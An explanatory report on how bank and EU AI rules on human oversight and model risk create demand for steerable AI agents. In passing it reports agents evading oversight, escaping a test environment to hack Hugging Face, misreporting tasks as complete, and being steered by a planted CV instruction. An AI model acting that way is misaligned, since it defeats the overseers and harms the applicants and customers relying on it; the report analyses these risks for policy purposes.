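# Human-oversight and model-risk rules as a source of demand for steerable AI

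## How a rule can create demand for steerable AI

Laws and regulators limit how banks, hospitals, employers and transport companies may use AI. Some rules require a person to oversee the system. Others require reasons for its decisions, evidence that it performs well, or a way to stop it. Organisations under these rules may therefore need AI that people can direct, which gives AI developers a commercial reason to supply it. It is unclear how strong that reason is, and whether it applies to the AI model itself or only to the software and staff around it.

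A hypothetical bank wants AI to handle the paperwork on its business loans. Two vendors each offer it an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to take actions over several steps rather than only returning an answer. Both agents collect the borrower's documents, check them against the bank's lending rules and prepare the contract. One then closes the file and releases the money by itself. The other stops before any money moves, shows a loan officer what it has found, and waits for approval.

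This bank is imaginary, but real banks already see time savings large enough to make the choice hard. PYMNTS's *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days* (2026) reports that the Pennsylvania bank closed select commercial loans in seven days in an AI pilot, compared with a typical 30 to 60. PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026) reports that AI agents at First Internet Bank of Indiana cut the compliance review of a government-backed small-business loan from eight to ten hours to under one. If an officer there spent two hours checking each file, the bank would still save at least five hours, but repeating the whole review would eliminate the savings. A bank that buys the stopping agent therefore has an ongoing reason to keep the check short, and a short check may catch few problems.

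Cao (2026) argues in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* that what an agent can do is only part of the decision. The bank also has to settle how far it will delegate, what an error would cost, and who can step in.

### Autonomy, steerability and coherence

The two loan agents differ in autonomy, which is how much a system decides and does without a person approving each step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) describes five levels, named after the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent that stops is at the approver level. It turns to the loan officer when something fails, the risk is high or an action needs consent, and the bank can set those conditions beforehand. The agent that closes files alone is at the observer level, where the user can only read activity logs and press an emergency off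 switch. The paper leaves open how to keep approvals from becoming meaningless at the approver level, and what happens after somebody presses the switch at the observer level. The second question matters a good deal if the borrower has signed and the money has not arrived.

Steerability is how reliably an AI system follows, and continues to accept, instructions, limits, corrections and stop commands from the people entitled to give them. It can vary independently of autonomy. An agent might close two hundred files overnight without consulting anyone and still halt within a second of an officer's command. Another might ask for approval at every step but, when refused, reopen the same loan under a new file number.

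Machine-learning researchers often define steerability more narrowly. *STEER-BENCH* (2025) defines it as a language model's ability to adapt its output to guidance, preferences, norms or constraints from users or developers. Steerability improved with model size across the 13 models it tested. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) got less encouraging results by also counting changes that nobody had requested. Text that is harder to read is often more formal too, and the models' rewriting reflected that link, so they had more trouble with requests that went against it. Neither larger nor newer models reduced overall steering error by much. Both studies examined text from models released in 2025 or earlier. A bank also needs to know whether an agent will stop when told to in the middle of a task.

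Coherence is the degree to which a system's choices serve one consistent set of goals. An agent that approves a loan on Monday and rejects an identical one on Tuesday is not very coherent. Coherence alone doesn't determine how an agent will respond to an officer's objection. A coherent agent might treat the objection as a reason to stop or as an obstacle to closing the file.

Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, expect competition to favour systems that pursue goals coherently and with little supervision. Waiting for human approval takes time and adds to the wage bill, and a system with inconsistent goals undoes some of its own work. On this view, a bank whose agent completes loan files without human approval lends faster and more cheaply than a rival that supervises its agent closely. Supervision then declines as the rival loses customers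 and vendors build the kind of agent that sells.

Others expect buyers to pay for systems that stay under their direction. A bank wants an agent to approve the loans the bank would have approved itself, on terms it can defend, and an agent focused only on closing files could fail to do that. Galletti (2026) warns in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an agent can do damage without malfunctioning. It can take an unexpected action in pursuit of its assigned goal, and the bank may struggle to spot this in real time. More autonomy also demands more rigorous governance, a principle that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) applies by using Feng and colleagues' five levels to sort a company's agents by risk.

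### From the rule to the model

Regulation matters to this dispute because it can make direction compulsory. If every bank must have an approval step, no bank loses customers to another bank that skips it. But a rule of this kind usually lands some distance from the AI model. It binds the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its work. The provider, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market, may feel it only through what deployers will and won't buy. (Article 14 of the EU AI Act is different, since it sets requirements for the design of the system itself.)

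Guidance can put pressure on a deployer even when it isn't legally binding. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), in June and the final guidance on 15 October. The final version calls on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). This closely matches the approver-level loan agent. The FSB's practices are not mandatory, but the law firm Linklaters, commenting on the draft in *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, thought that firms might treat them as a baseline and that supervisors might come to use them to judge whether firms meet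 their existing duties.

In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, gave its examiners a framework for evaluating AI in banks (OCC, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework does not establish supervisory expectations for the banks themselves ("super intelligence" is the agency's new term for AI). Still, a bank that can read the framework has some reason to prepare for it.

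The next step is procurement. In its draft, the FSB advises firms buying AI to examine how far the design allows meaningful human oversight, and how much oversight the provider will supply when it releases a new version. It also advises contract terms that provide for monitoring, audit, information and exit. The FSB found that some internationally active banks already do much of this. They request standard disclosures from vendors, require notice of changes in their contracts, and check release notes for unapproved AI features. A tender for the loan agent might require it to pause above a certain sum, record every tool it uses, and, when told to stop, leave the file in a state that a person can finish.

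A provider can meet such a tender in two ways. It can add external controls around the model, such as permissions, approval steps, logs and stop mechanisms, without changing the model itself. Or it can change the model's trained behaviour, such as how it follows instructions or accepts correction. The FSB's draft contains many external controls, including a second authorisation for transactions above a set value and a ban on direct access to payment systems. It also recommends that staff try to coerce an agent into acting outside its limits, and how the agent responds depends partly on its training.

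External controls are attractive because they apply whatever the agent is inclined to do, as when a payment system requires two signatures. Vendors can also sell them to banks and leave them out for everybody else at little cost, whereas retraining may alter the product for every customer. But external controls cover only the actions somebody foresaw, and they can fail. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, an incident that The Express Tribune lists among those worrying policymakers. Trained behaviour matters most when the controls fail or don't cover what the agent is doing.

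The demand can also stop at the deployer, which may add its own controls instead of requiring a more steerable model from the provider. In one of the FSB's worked examples, an insurer wants a language model to help process claims, but the vendor admits that it does not fully understand how the model arrives at its outputs. The insurer goes ahead and pays for compensating controls. It grounds the model in its own documents, gives it to only some of its claims staff, trains them, has qualified people check the output, and lets nothing go straight to customers. Warranties and indemnities can push some of the cost back to the vendor. The draft contemplates turning the vendor away only when no compensating control brings the risk within the firm's limits, which is when the provider starts losing sales.

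### Four things a rule may require

"Human oversight" and "responsible use" cover at least four separate requirements: a person in charge, a reason for each decision, evidence of reliable performance, and the ability to stop the system. Meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting any of the others.

Under human-in-the-loop oversight, a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. The FSB's draft suggests this where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim. Under human-on-the-loop oversight, a person watches a running system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The draft's example is a chatbot that handles routine enquiries and alerts staff when a customer sounds frustrated. Both are vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and the FSB advises firms to investigate reviewers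 who approve everything unchanged. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) cites an earlier warning that the human in the loop may become an "empty procedural shell".

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* offers a test of this requirement, which is whether a bank could name the one human accountable for each agent in its critical processes without making a phone call first. Suppose the bank whose agent closes files alone passes, but the officer it names reads the logs every morning, after the money has gone. The officer is accountable for the agent but can't stop the loan. In the terms of *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, the bank has oversight, which detects and remedies failures, but lacks control, which prevents them beforehand or as they happen.

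The requirement to give a reason depends on explainability, which is how far people can get true and usable reasons for a system's output. With a simple points-based scorecard, a lender can tell a rejected applicant exactly where they lost points, but the scorecard may still be poor at predicting who will repay. Under the FSB's draft, firms should in some cases consider a more explainable system even if it performs worse. A language model's reasons may be untrue, because it can list steps that differ from the ones it took to reach an answer. This finding worries the insurer in the FSB's example.

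Validation provides evidence of performance by checking whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. The FSB describes a retail lender whose machine-learning model beats the old one on several measures. The new model uses hundreds of variables in complex combinations, and the lender can't tell how it weighs them. The lender therefore has evidence that the model performs well but can't give adequate reasons for its decisions. In response, the lender removes variables that correlate with legally protected characteristics, sets a higher bar for performance, monitors the model closely, and runs the old model alongside it.

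A stop mechanism may shut a system down completely or gradually hand its work back to people, but neither makes the system work well. The FSB describes an agent for routine operational tasks that gets its steps from a language model, and so might duplicate tasks or do them in the wrong order. Such an agent could stop immediately when told to and still fail validation.

Only a requirement that people be able to stop the system directly demands steerability. A person in charge needs a steerable system to have any power, and the FSB's draft insists on "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", but a firm can appoint someone without buying such a system. Reasons for a system's decisions help an overseer decide when to intervene, but they don't make the system controllable. A lender could also produce excellent evidence that a system performs well even if nobody can redirect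 it.

### Behaviour, cost and stability

Whether a human-oversight or model-risk rule creates demand for steerable AI depends partly on what behaviour it requires from the system and the people around it. A rule that a bank can satisfy by putting a name on a form does not create that demand.

The bank pays for the loan officer's two hours, the borrower waits longer to close, and the provider pays for retraining, at least until it raises its prices. A deployer that spends staff time on oversight will look for AI that needs less oversight. That might be a more steerable model, or just one that makes fewer mistakes.

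A provider that expects a requirement to last can spread the cost of training over years of sales, while one that expects repeal will prefer an approval screen it can later remove. The recent record on stability is mixed. In April 2026 the OCC (2026), the Federal Reserve Board and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation rescinded earlier US guidance on model risk (the potential for loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused) and issued a replacement, as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden. The FSB moved towards closer supervision. Its June draft recommended that firms treat AI agents as "synthetic employees", but by October it had dropped the idea and instead told firms that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways", as The Express Tribune reports.

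## The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them while they run. Companies do not have to comply with this requirement yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

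Those products, such as medical devices and lifts, are in Annex I of the Act. The uses are in Annex III, under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit and health insurance), law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes.

The credit entry covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons. The hypothetical bank's loan agent deals with businesses, so it would probably fall outside Article 14 however much money it released. Hiring is a clearer example. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) maps common kinds of agent onto EU legislation, and it classes a recruitment agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates, books interviews and drafts rejection emails as high-risk.

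Suppose a supermarket chain buys such an agent to handle 9,000 applications a month. The vendor built it on a language model rented from an AI lab. Under the Act, the vendor is the provider and the supermarket is the deployer. The lab provides a general-purpose AI model, which comes under a separate chapter with different duties. Article 14 binds the vendor and affects the lab only through what the vendor will buy.

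Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk class if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or only do preparatory work for a human assessment. The part of the agent that books interviews might qualify if the vendor sold it separately. The ranking would not, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people. Vendors make and document this judgement themselves, and it can be difficult. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites an expert study of 106 uses of AI in which nearly 40% could not be conclusively classified.

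### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires a design, including suitable interface tools, that lets people oversee the system effectively during use. A log that only the vendor's engineers can read would not be enough.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. These risks include discrimination against applicants, but not the supermarket's own risk of hiring people who turn out to be bad at the job. Foreseeable misuse clearly includes a busy store manager treating the ranking as the decision.

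Paragraph 3 ties the amount of oversight to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. An agent that sends rejections itself therefore needs more oversight than one that drafts them for a recruiter. A vendor can reduce the oversight required by selling a less autonomous agent, but that agent need not be any more steerable.

The same paragraph sorts oversight measures into two kinds and requires at least one of them. The provider builds the first kind into the system before sale, "when technically feasible", and identifies the second for the deployer to carry out. For example, the vendor might build in a 24-hour hold on rejection emails and instruct the supermarket to have a recruiter read a sample before the hold ends.

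Paragraph 4, the most concrete, requires the vendor to supply the system so that the supermarket's overseers can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act lists these abilities but does not specify how to provide them, so the second and third columns here show only one way.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | What the vendor could build or write | What the supermarket could supply |
|---|---|---|
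| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, detect anomalies | Test results for different groups of applicants; an alert when rejection rates shift | A recruiter who knows what a normal month looks like and has time to check |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | A screen that hides the score until the recruiter has noted a first impression | Training, and targets that don't punish disagreement with the agent |
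| (c) Interpret the output correctly | A plain statement of what the score measures, with the CV passages behind it | Staff who know the jobs well enough to question the score |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A control that restores a rejected applicant and keeps her restored | Authority to use the control without asking a manager |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A stop that freezes email and calendar access and lists what has already gone out | A named person on duty whenever the agent runs |

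The first three abilities concern what the overseer knows. Point (b) is an odd requirement for a vendor because the tendency belongs to the overseer, and experiments would have to show whether awareness of it helps people catch more errors. Steerability becomes relevant with points (d) and (e). The power to override does little good if the recruiter restores an applicant on Monday and the agent rejects her again on Tuesday. A "safe state" is also hard to reach once 3,000 of 7,000 rejections have been sent and half the interview slots are full.

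Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd by comparing camera images with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where the check might matter most, if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Even where it applies, the rule governs what people do with the system's output and does not require any change to the recognition model itself.

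### What the supermarket has to do

Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, here the supermarket. It must follow the vendor's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must monitor the agent and suspend it if a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights appears. It must also give the agent suitably representative data, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. In some cases, applicants can demand an explanation of the system's role. This right overlaps with data-protection law.

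Most of this oversight depends on what the vendor supplies under three other articles. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. Article 13 requires instructions that let the deployer interpret the output and that describe the oversight measures. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Article 15 bears heavily on who can steer an agent. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic's model Claude, while running an office vending machine, gave employees steep discounts because they asked. A job applicant could try something similar by hiding a line in a CV that tells the agent to rank it first. Nannini and colleagues argue that an instruction in the model's prompt is not a security control, because the model might not follow it. On their reading, the vendor has to remove the forbidden action from the software interface. An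 agent that summarises emails, for example, should be able to read the inbox but not send or delete anything.

The vendor must produce technical documentation, risk assessments, test results and instructions. A prudent supermarket would keep a record of who its overseers are, what training they had, and when they stepped in. It would not normally have to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, which covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that use AI for consumer credit or for life and health insurance. A bank that used AI to score consumers' credit would have to complete one before deployment. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a draft of the template that deployers will have to use for these assessments.

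Lawyers disagree about how much Article 26 adds. The provider must design oversight measures and specify which ones the deployer should implement, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no provision that clearly obliges the deployer to implement them. They read the deployer's duty to monitor as passive observation, with suspension if a risk appears. They think the duty to follow instructions doesn't clearly extend to setting up complex oversight.

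The gap may be smaller than that, because the vendor has to put the oversight measures in the instructions, and a supermarket that ignores them isn't following the instructions. Article 26(3) also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources to implement the measures the provider indicates, which makes little sense if the measures are optional. But the wording is loose enough for a deployer to argue that they are, and a vendor that writes vague instructions leaves its customers with vague duties. Vendors have a commercial reason to write them vaguely, since a demanding manual makes the agent look expensive.

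Article 99 of the Act as adopted in 2024 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of the provider's or deployer's duties. The maximum is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small firms. A supermarket chain with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million.

### Agents that outrun their overseers

A recruiter who spent two minutes on each of the 9,000 applications would need 300 hours a month, roughly two full-time jobs. The agent could finish them all overnight. As with the bank's loan files, a full review would take up much of the time saved. Gardhouse and colleagues see the same problem for agents in general.

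Stopping an agent or reversing its actions can also be difficult. Someone must specify in advance what triggers an automatic kill switch, and an agent in a novel situation may do harm that no trigger covers. Rolling back requires a safe earlier state to return to. A vendor can restore a database, but nobody can undo a rejection once the applicant has taken another job. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that Article 14(4) rests on the naive assumptions that overseers can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing it is technically feasible.

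Nannini and colleagues treat the text as workable and ask how to comply with it. They distinguish oversight after an action, oversight during it, and continuous monitoring. For irreversible actions, oversight afterwards is not enough if the provider's own risk assessment finds that the remaining risk would be unacceptable. The system then needs confirmation prompts, an undo function where possible, or automation limits that the deployer can adjust.

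Nannini and colleagues would also set the level of oversight separately for each action while the agent is running. For example, the same action by the same agent deserves more scrutiny when a credit score is close to the approval threshold, because a wrong outcome is more likely. In the supermarket's case, the agent might send clear rejections after a sample check but hold any applicant within a few points of the cut-off for a recruiter. The software would trace which later steps depend on the held cases and carry on with the rest. According to Nannini and colleagues, no existing infrastructure fully meets this requirement. The approach also relies heavily on the agent's uncertainty estimates. If the agent were confidently wrong about career gaps, those applicants would bypass the recruiter.

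A more awkward problem is that the agent may evade oversight. A language model's training text contains many examples of people and organisations doing so, and later training by trial and error can reward evasion when it helps with the task. Nannini and colleagues infer that a model might evade its overseers even when its prompt clearly forbids this, so oversight has to include external constraints. They cite tests of deployed agents that reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. A supermarket that wants to know whether the agent restored an applicant should therefore check the applicant database rather than rely on the agent's report.

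Nannini and colleagues also worry that an agent may gradually drift from the system the vendor assessed before sale, as it builds up memory between sessions or finds new ways of combining its tools. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a concept developed in product law for discrete changes such as a software update. They recommend taking regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and policies, and monitoring it against the original baseline. They conclude that if a vendor can't trace the drift at all, a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements.

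That conclusion dates from April 2026, when the duties were due to apply that August. They are now due to apply from December 2027, and the conclusion describes the position from then. If regulators adopted it, vendors would have to sell agents whose behaviour stays fixed, and an agent that kept learning while in use would be at a disadvantage in hiring and credit however well it performed.

### Oversight in advance

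Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) reply in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people can do much of the overseeing before the agent acts. They accept that approving every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, and that looking only at overall patterns catches some harms too late. They propose that the person in charge write a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints, values and conditions for handing a case back. The agent works within this agenda. Afterwards, the person compares the agent's actions and logged justifications with the agenda, then revises the agenda for the next round.

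The supermarket's agenda might forbid the agent to reject anyone solely for a gap in employment, and require it to hand over any application that mentions a disability and to pause after every 200 rejections. Suppose a recruiter then finds that the agent has been rejecting people who can't work Sundays, many of them carers. The agent followed the agenda, but it was inadequate, so the recruiter adds the missing consideration. Reviewing decisions one at a time might never have exposed the pattern, since each rejection would look reasonable.

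The framework requires technology that lets people express the agenda as reasons and not merely as a flat list of rules, check the agent's conduct against it, and change what the agent does by modifying the agenda. Baum and colleagues match these three requirements to points (a), (c), (d) and (e) of Article 14(4). They suggest that writing the agenda could fall to the deployer under Article 26, while Article 14 would oblige the provider to build an agent that can accept one. It is uncertain whether writing a detailed agenda would modify the system so much that the deployer becomes a provider, with all of a provider's duties.

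Advance oversight fits the Act's requirements well, but not fully without some intervention while the agent runs. Point (d) requires an overseer to be able to set aside the output "in any particular situation", which an agenda written in advance can't guarantee. Baum and colleagues present advance oversight as a complement to such intervention, and the agenda's hand-over conditions determine when a person steps in.

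They also acknowledge that agendas and inspection records might give the appearance of control when nobody is exercising it. They think their framework makes this easier to recognise but does not prevent it. The framework also covers only a single human principal, and they say that extending it to an institution would take further work. That is a serious limitation for the supermarket, where the legal department might write the agenda, a recruiter inspect the results and the vendor control the updates.

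Baum and colleagues argue that the record of deployed agents indicates that current technology doesn't meet the three demands in any substantial sense. If effective oversight of a high-risk agent requires advance oversight, they conclude, companies should defer deployment until the technology meets those demands. Their position is close to that of Nannini and colleagues, who would keep agents with untraceable drift off the market. Both positions give developers a reason to make agents more steerable, if regulators are willing to enforce them.

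### Late standards and a later deadline

Much of what Article 14 means in practice will depend on harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

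The first harmonised standard is EN 18286, on quality management. The Commission announced its listing in the EU's Official Journal on 19 October 2026, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports. The standard on human oversight is still a draft. An earlier version of prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and oversight together, but the standards body has since split it. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* now covers only logging, and Part 3 covers human oversight. DIN, the German standards institute, published Part 3 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August, with comments open until 7 October.

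DIN's published table of contents shows where the drafters saw difficulty. It has clauses on reaction times, overload, and the technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention. Others set conditions for leaving measures to the deployer, limit the residual risk of doing so, and cover testing for automation bias. Disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and moving to a safe state have separate entries, so the drafters treat them as distinct functions, and a vendor may need more than a single stop button to cover them all.

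Guidance on which systems are high-risk is also unfinished. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. They cover human involvement and agentic systems, among other topics, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The consultation closed on 23 July after an extension, and Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. There was no sign of one by early December. The final text will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also plans guidelines on the high-risk requirements themselves, according to its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

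The missing standards were a main argument for the delay, along with the slow creation of national authorities to enforce the Act. Without a standard, a vendor has to show directly that its oversight is "effective" and "proportionate", and may build an expensive system only to learn later that the standard requires a different one. European banks welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*), although the duty to tell customers they are dealing with a chatbot still applied from August.

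An argument against the delay is that employers and lenders already use these systems, so applicants will go another sixteen months without the protection that the Act promised them from August 2026. The Act as adopted also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the duties apply, unless their design later changes significantly. If that cut-off moves with the deadline, vendors will have sixteen more months to sell systems that are exempt from Article 14. Agents may benefit less from this exemption than older software, because vendors update them so often.

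The delay also weakens the signal of demand to vendors, since two missed deadlines and a postponement give them some reason to expect another delay. But imposing duties before anyone knew how to meet them might have produced a lot of paperwork and little oversight. The case for waiting depends on the standards being finished well before December 2027, and their record so far is not encouraging.

Employers still face some constraints in the meantime. Nannini and colleagues point to guidance that the Spanish data protection authority issued in February 2026. Under that guidance, an agent should have human oversight if it combines untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action that affects people. The supermarket's agent could well do all three, since it reads CVs from strangers, handles their personal details and turns them down.

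### How much has to be in the model

Two phrases in Article 14 largely determine whether it affects AI models or only the software around them. The first is "when technically feasible", which qualifies the duty to build measures into the system. Because the system includes more than the model, the vendor can meet this duty by putting the stop control in the software that passes the model's commands to the email server, without changing the model or telling the lab. Paragraph 3 also allows deployer measures as an alternative, so a vendor might argue that it can leave a feasible measure to the supermarket, unless the final standard restricts that choice.

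The second phrase, "as appropriate and proportionate", qualifies all five abilities in paragraph 4. Nannini and colleagues take it to mean that a person must approve an action beforehand only where the risk would otherwise be unacceptable. The two-person biometric check is the one fixed requirement. Their reading is sensible, and a rule requiring approval of every action would have been obsolete within a year or two. But the vendor usually carries out the risk assessment and the compliance check itself, so the company that pays for an oversight feature is also the first to decide whether it is proportionate, though an authority can disagree later.

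Industry also has a large influence on the standards. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the committee responsible draws its members largely from companies, with little participation by academics and civil society. In November the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration, asked the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

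The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models don't close the gap. A voluntary code of practice under those rules lists loss of control among the systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models must address, but Gardhouse and colleagues find almost nothing in it about how to keep an agent under control, such as model-level emergency stops. They also doubt that labs must disclose enough for a vendor to judge how a model will behave under oversight. A vendor looking for a model that accepts correction may therefore have no good way to identify one.

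The duty still gives buyers and vendors indirect reasons to pay more for trained steerability. A model that tries to get around its controls increases the risk the vendor must document, and one that hands over the right cases saves the supermarket some of its 300 hours. But the legal analysis that gives the most weight to evasion recommends external constraints, because nobody can establish a model's good behaviour by instructing it. Vendors that follow this advice will spend first on permissions, logs and approval software.

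The draft standard's clause on infeasible real-time intervention could change that balance. If the final version lets a vendor rely on checks the next morning after recording that nobody can review 7,000 rejections overnight, the vendor can leave the agent unchanged. The choice of model begins to matter if the vendor must instead show that the agent will slow down, hold doubtful cases and stay stopped when a recruiter stops it.

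## US bank guidance on model risk, from 2011 to 2026

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is about whether people can oversee and stop an AI system. US bank supervisors were initially concerned that a bank might lend or invest based on a wrong number. Their guidance on model risk predates today's language models and focuses mainly on whether a model's estimates are reliable.

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the guidance, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, on 4 April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with a shorter and looser text, SR 26-2, which the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. A footnote in the new text excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't cover the business-loan agents in the earlier example.

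### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

The OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a quantitative method that uses theories and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Credit scores and forecasts of trading losses are both models in this sense. The inputs can be somebody's judgement, as long as the output is a number.

Such a model can harm a bank if it contains an error. Even a sound model can do harm if the bank misuses it, for instance by applying one built on salaried borrowers to the self-employed. Both risks were fresh in supervisors' minds in 2011. According to the American Banker column that proposed the phone-call test, banks before the 2008 crisis relied on complex models that underestimated how far losses would coincide, and too few independent people questioned those models.

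The main remedy from the OCC and the Federal Reserve was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed and objective people who can get a model changed. These people need incentives, competence and influence. The agencies doubted that a model's users would challenge it by themselves, since people rarely dispute a result that favours them. A lending manager with a bonus tied to loan volume, for example, has little reason to question a model that predicts few defaults.

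This reasoning led to separate validation teams. The agencies wanted validation done mainly by people who neither built nor used the model and had no stake in the result. Banks could tie validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. The agencies also expected risk-control staff to have the authority to restrict a model's use, and banks to reject a model whose faults were too severe to fix.

The agencies also asked each bank to keep a firm-wide inventory so that validators would know which models existed. The inventory was to record each model's purpose, the sources of its inputs, who was responsible for it, any restrictions on its use, and the date of its last validation. Banks were to review each model at least once a year and validate any material change. Internal auditors then checked whether the validators were doing their work.

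The bank pays for all this work. If a bank had 400 models and each annual review took one person two working weeks, it would need about seventeen full-time reviewers for its existing models alone. A vendor whose product is easy to validate saves its customer some of that time.

### Sorting models by risk

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) narrows the definition of a model to a "complex" quantitative method and excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The definition would cover a regression that turns twenty facts about a borrower into a probability of default, but normally not a rule that rejects anyone with a recent bankruptcy.

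The agencies separate a model's inherent risk from its materiality. Inherent risk comes from the model itself, including its complexity, assumptions and data quality. Materiality depends on the model's purpose and on exposure, which is how much the output matters to the bank's decisions. A complex neural network that predicts queues at branches has high inherent risk and low materiality, while a simple regression that sets the reserves for $20 billion of mortgages has low inherent risk and high materiality.

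A bank may only need to list an immaterial model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. Material models warrant more rigorous work, and the work increases with the model's complexity. This gives a bank a mild reason to prefer the simpler of two models that predict equally well.

The new text keeps the concept of effective challenge, which requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. Validation still has three parts.

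Reviewers assess conceptual soundness by examining the model's design, assumptions, data and early tests. Some machine-learning models have little theory to examine, and the agencies accept that it may be more practical to measure which inputs drive the output or to compare the model with another one. Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what later happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

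Validation generally comes before a model's first use. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it, but sound practice is then to inform the relevant people of the model's limits and to restrict or closely monitor its use.

### A default forecast that misses

Outcomes analysis is the easiest of the three parts to show with numbers. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 200 of its 10,000 small-business loans, or 2%, will default within a year, and 260 do.

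Some gap between predicted and actual defaults is normal even for a perfect model. If the loans default independently of each other, the standard deviation of the count is √(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of loans and p is the probability of default. Here that is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 14. A bank that accepted anything within two standard deviations would accept 172 to 228 defaults. The actual count is 60 above the predicted 200, or about 4.3 standard deviations. With a correct model and independent defaults, 260 or more defaults would occur in roughly two years out of 100,000, so the bank should review the model.

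But loan defaults are correlated, because a recession or a rise in interest rates hits thousands of borrowers at once. Suppose the true default rate is 1.5% in good years and 2.5% in bad ones, good and bad years are equally common, and the model predicts the long-run average of 2%. A bad year then brings 250 defaults on average, so 260 is unremarkable. Over all years the standard deviation is about 52, which puts 260 little more than one standard deviation above the predicted 200.

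A very small correlation can do this. If every pair of loans has the same correlation ρ, the variance becomes np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. The good and bad years in the example correspond to a ρ of about 0.0013, which would be hard to notice in any two loans but multiplies the variance of the whole portfolio almost fourteenfold.

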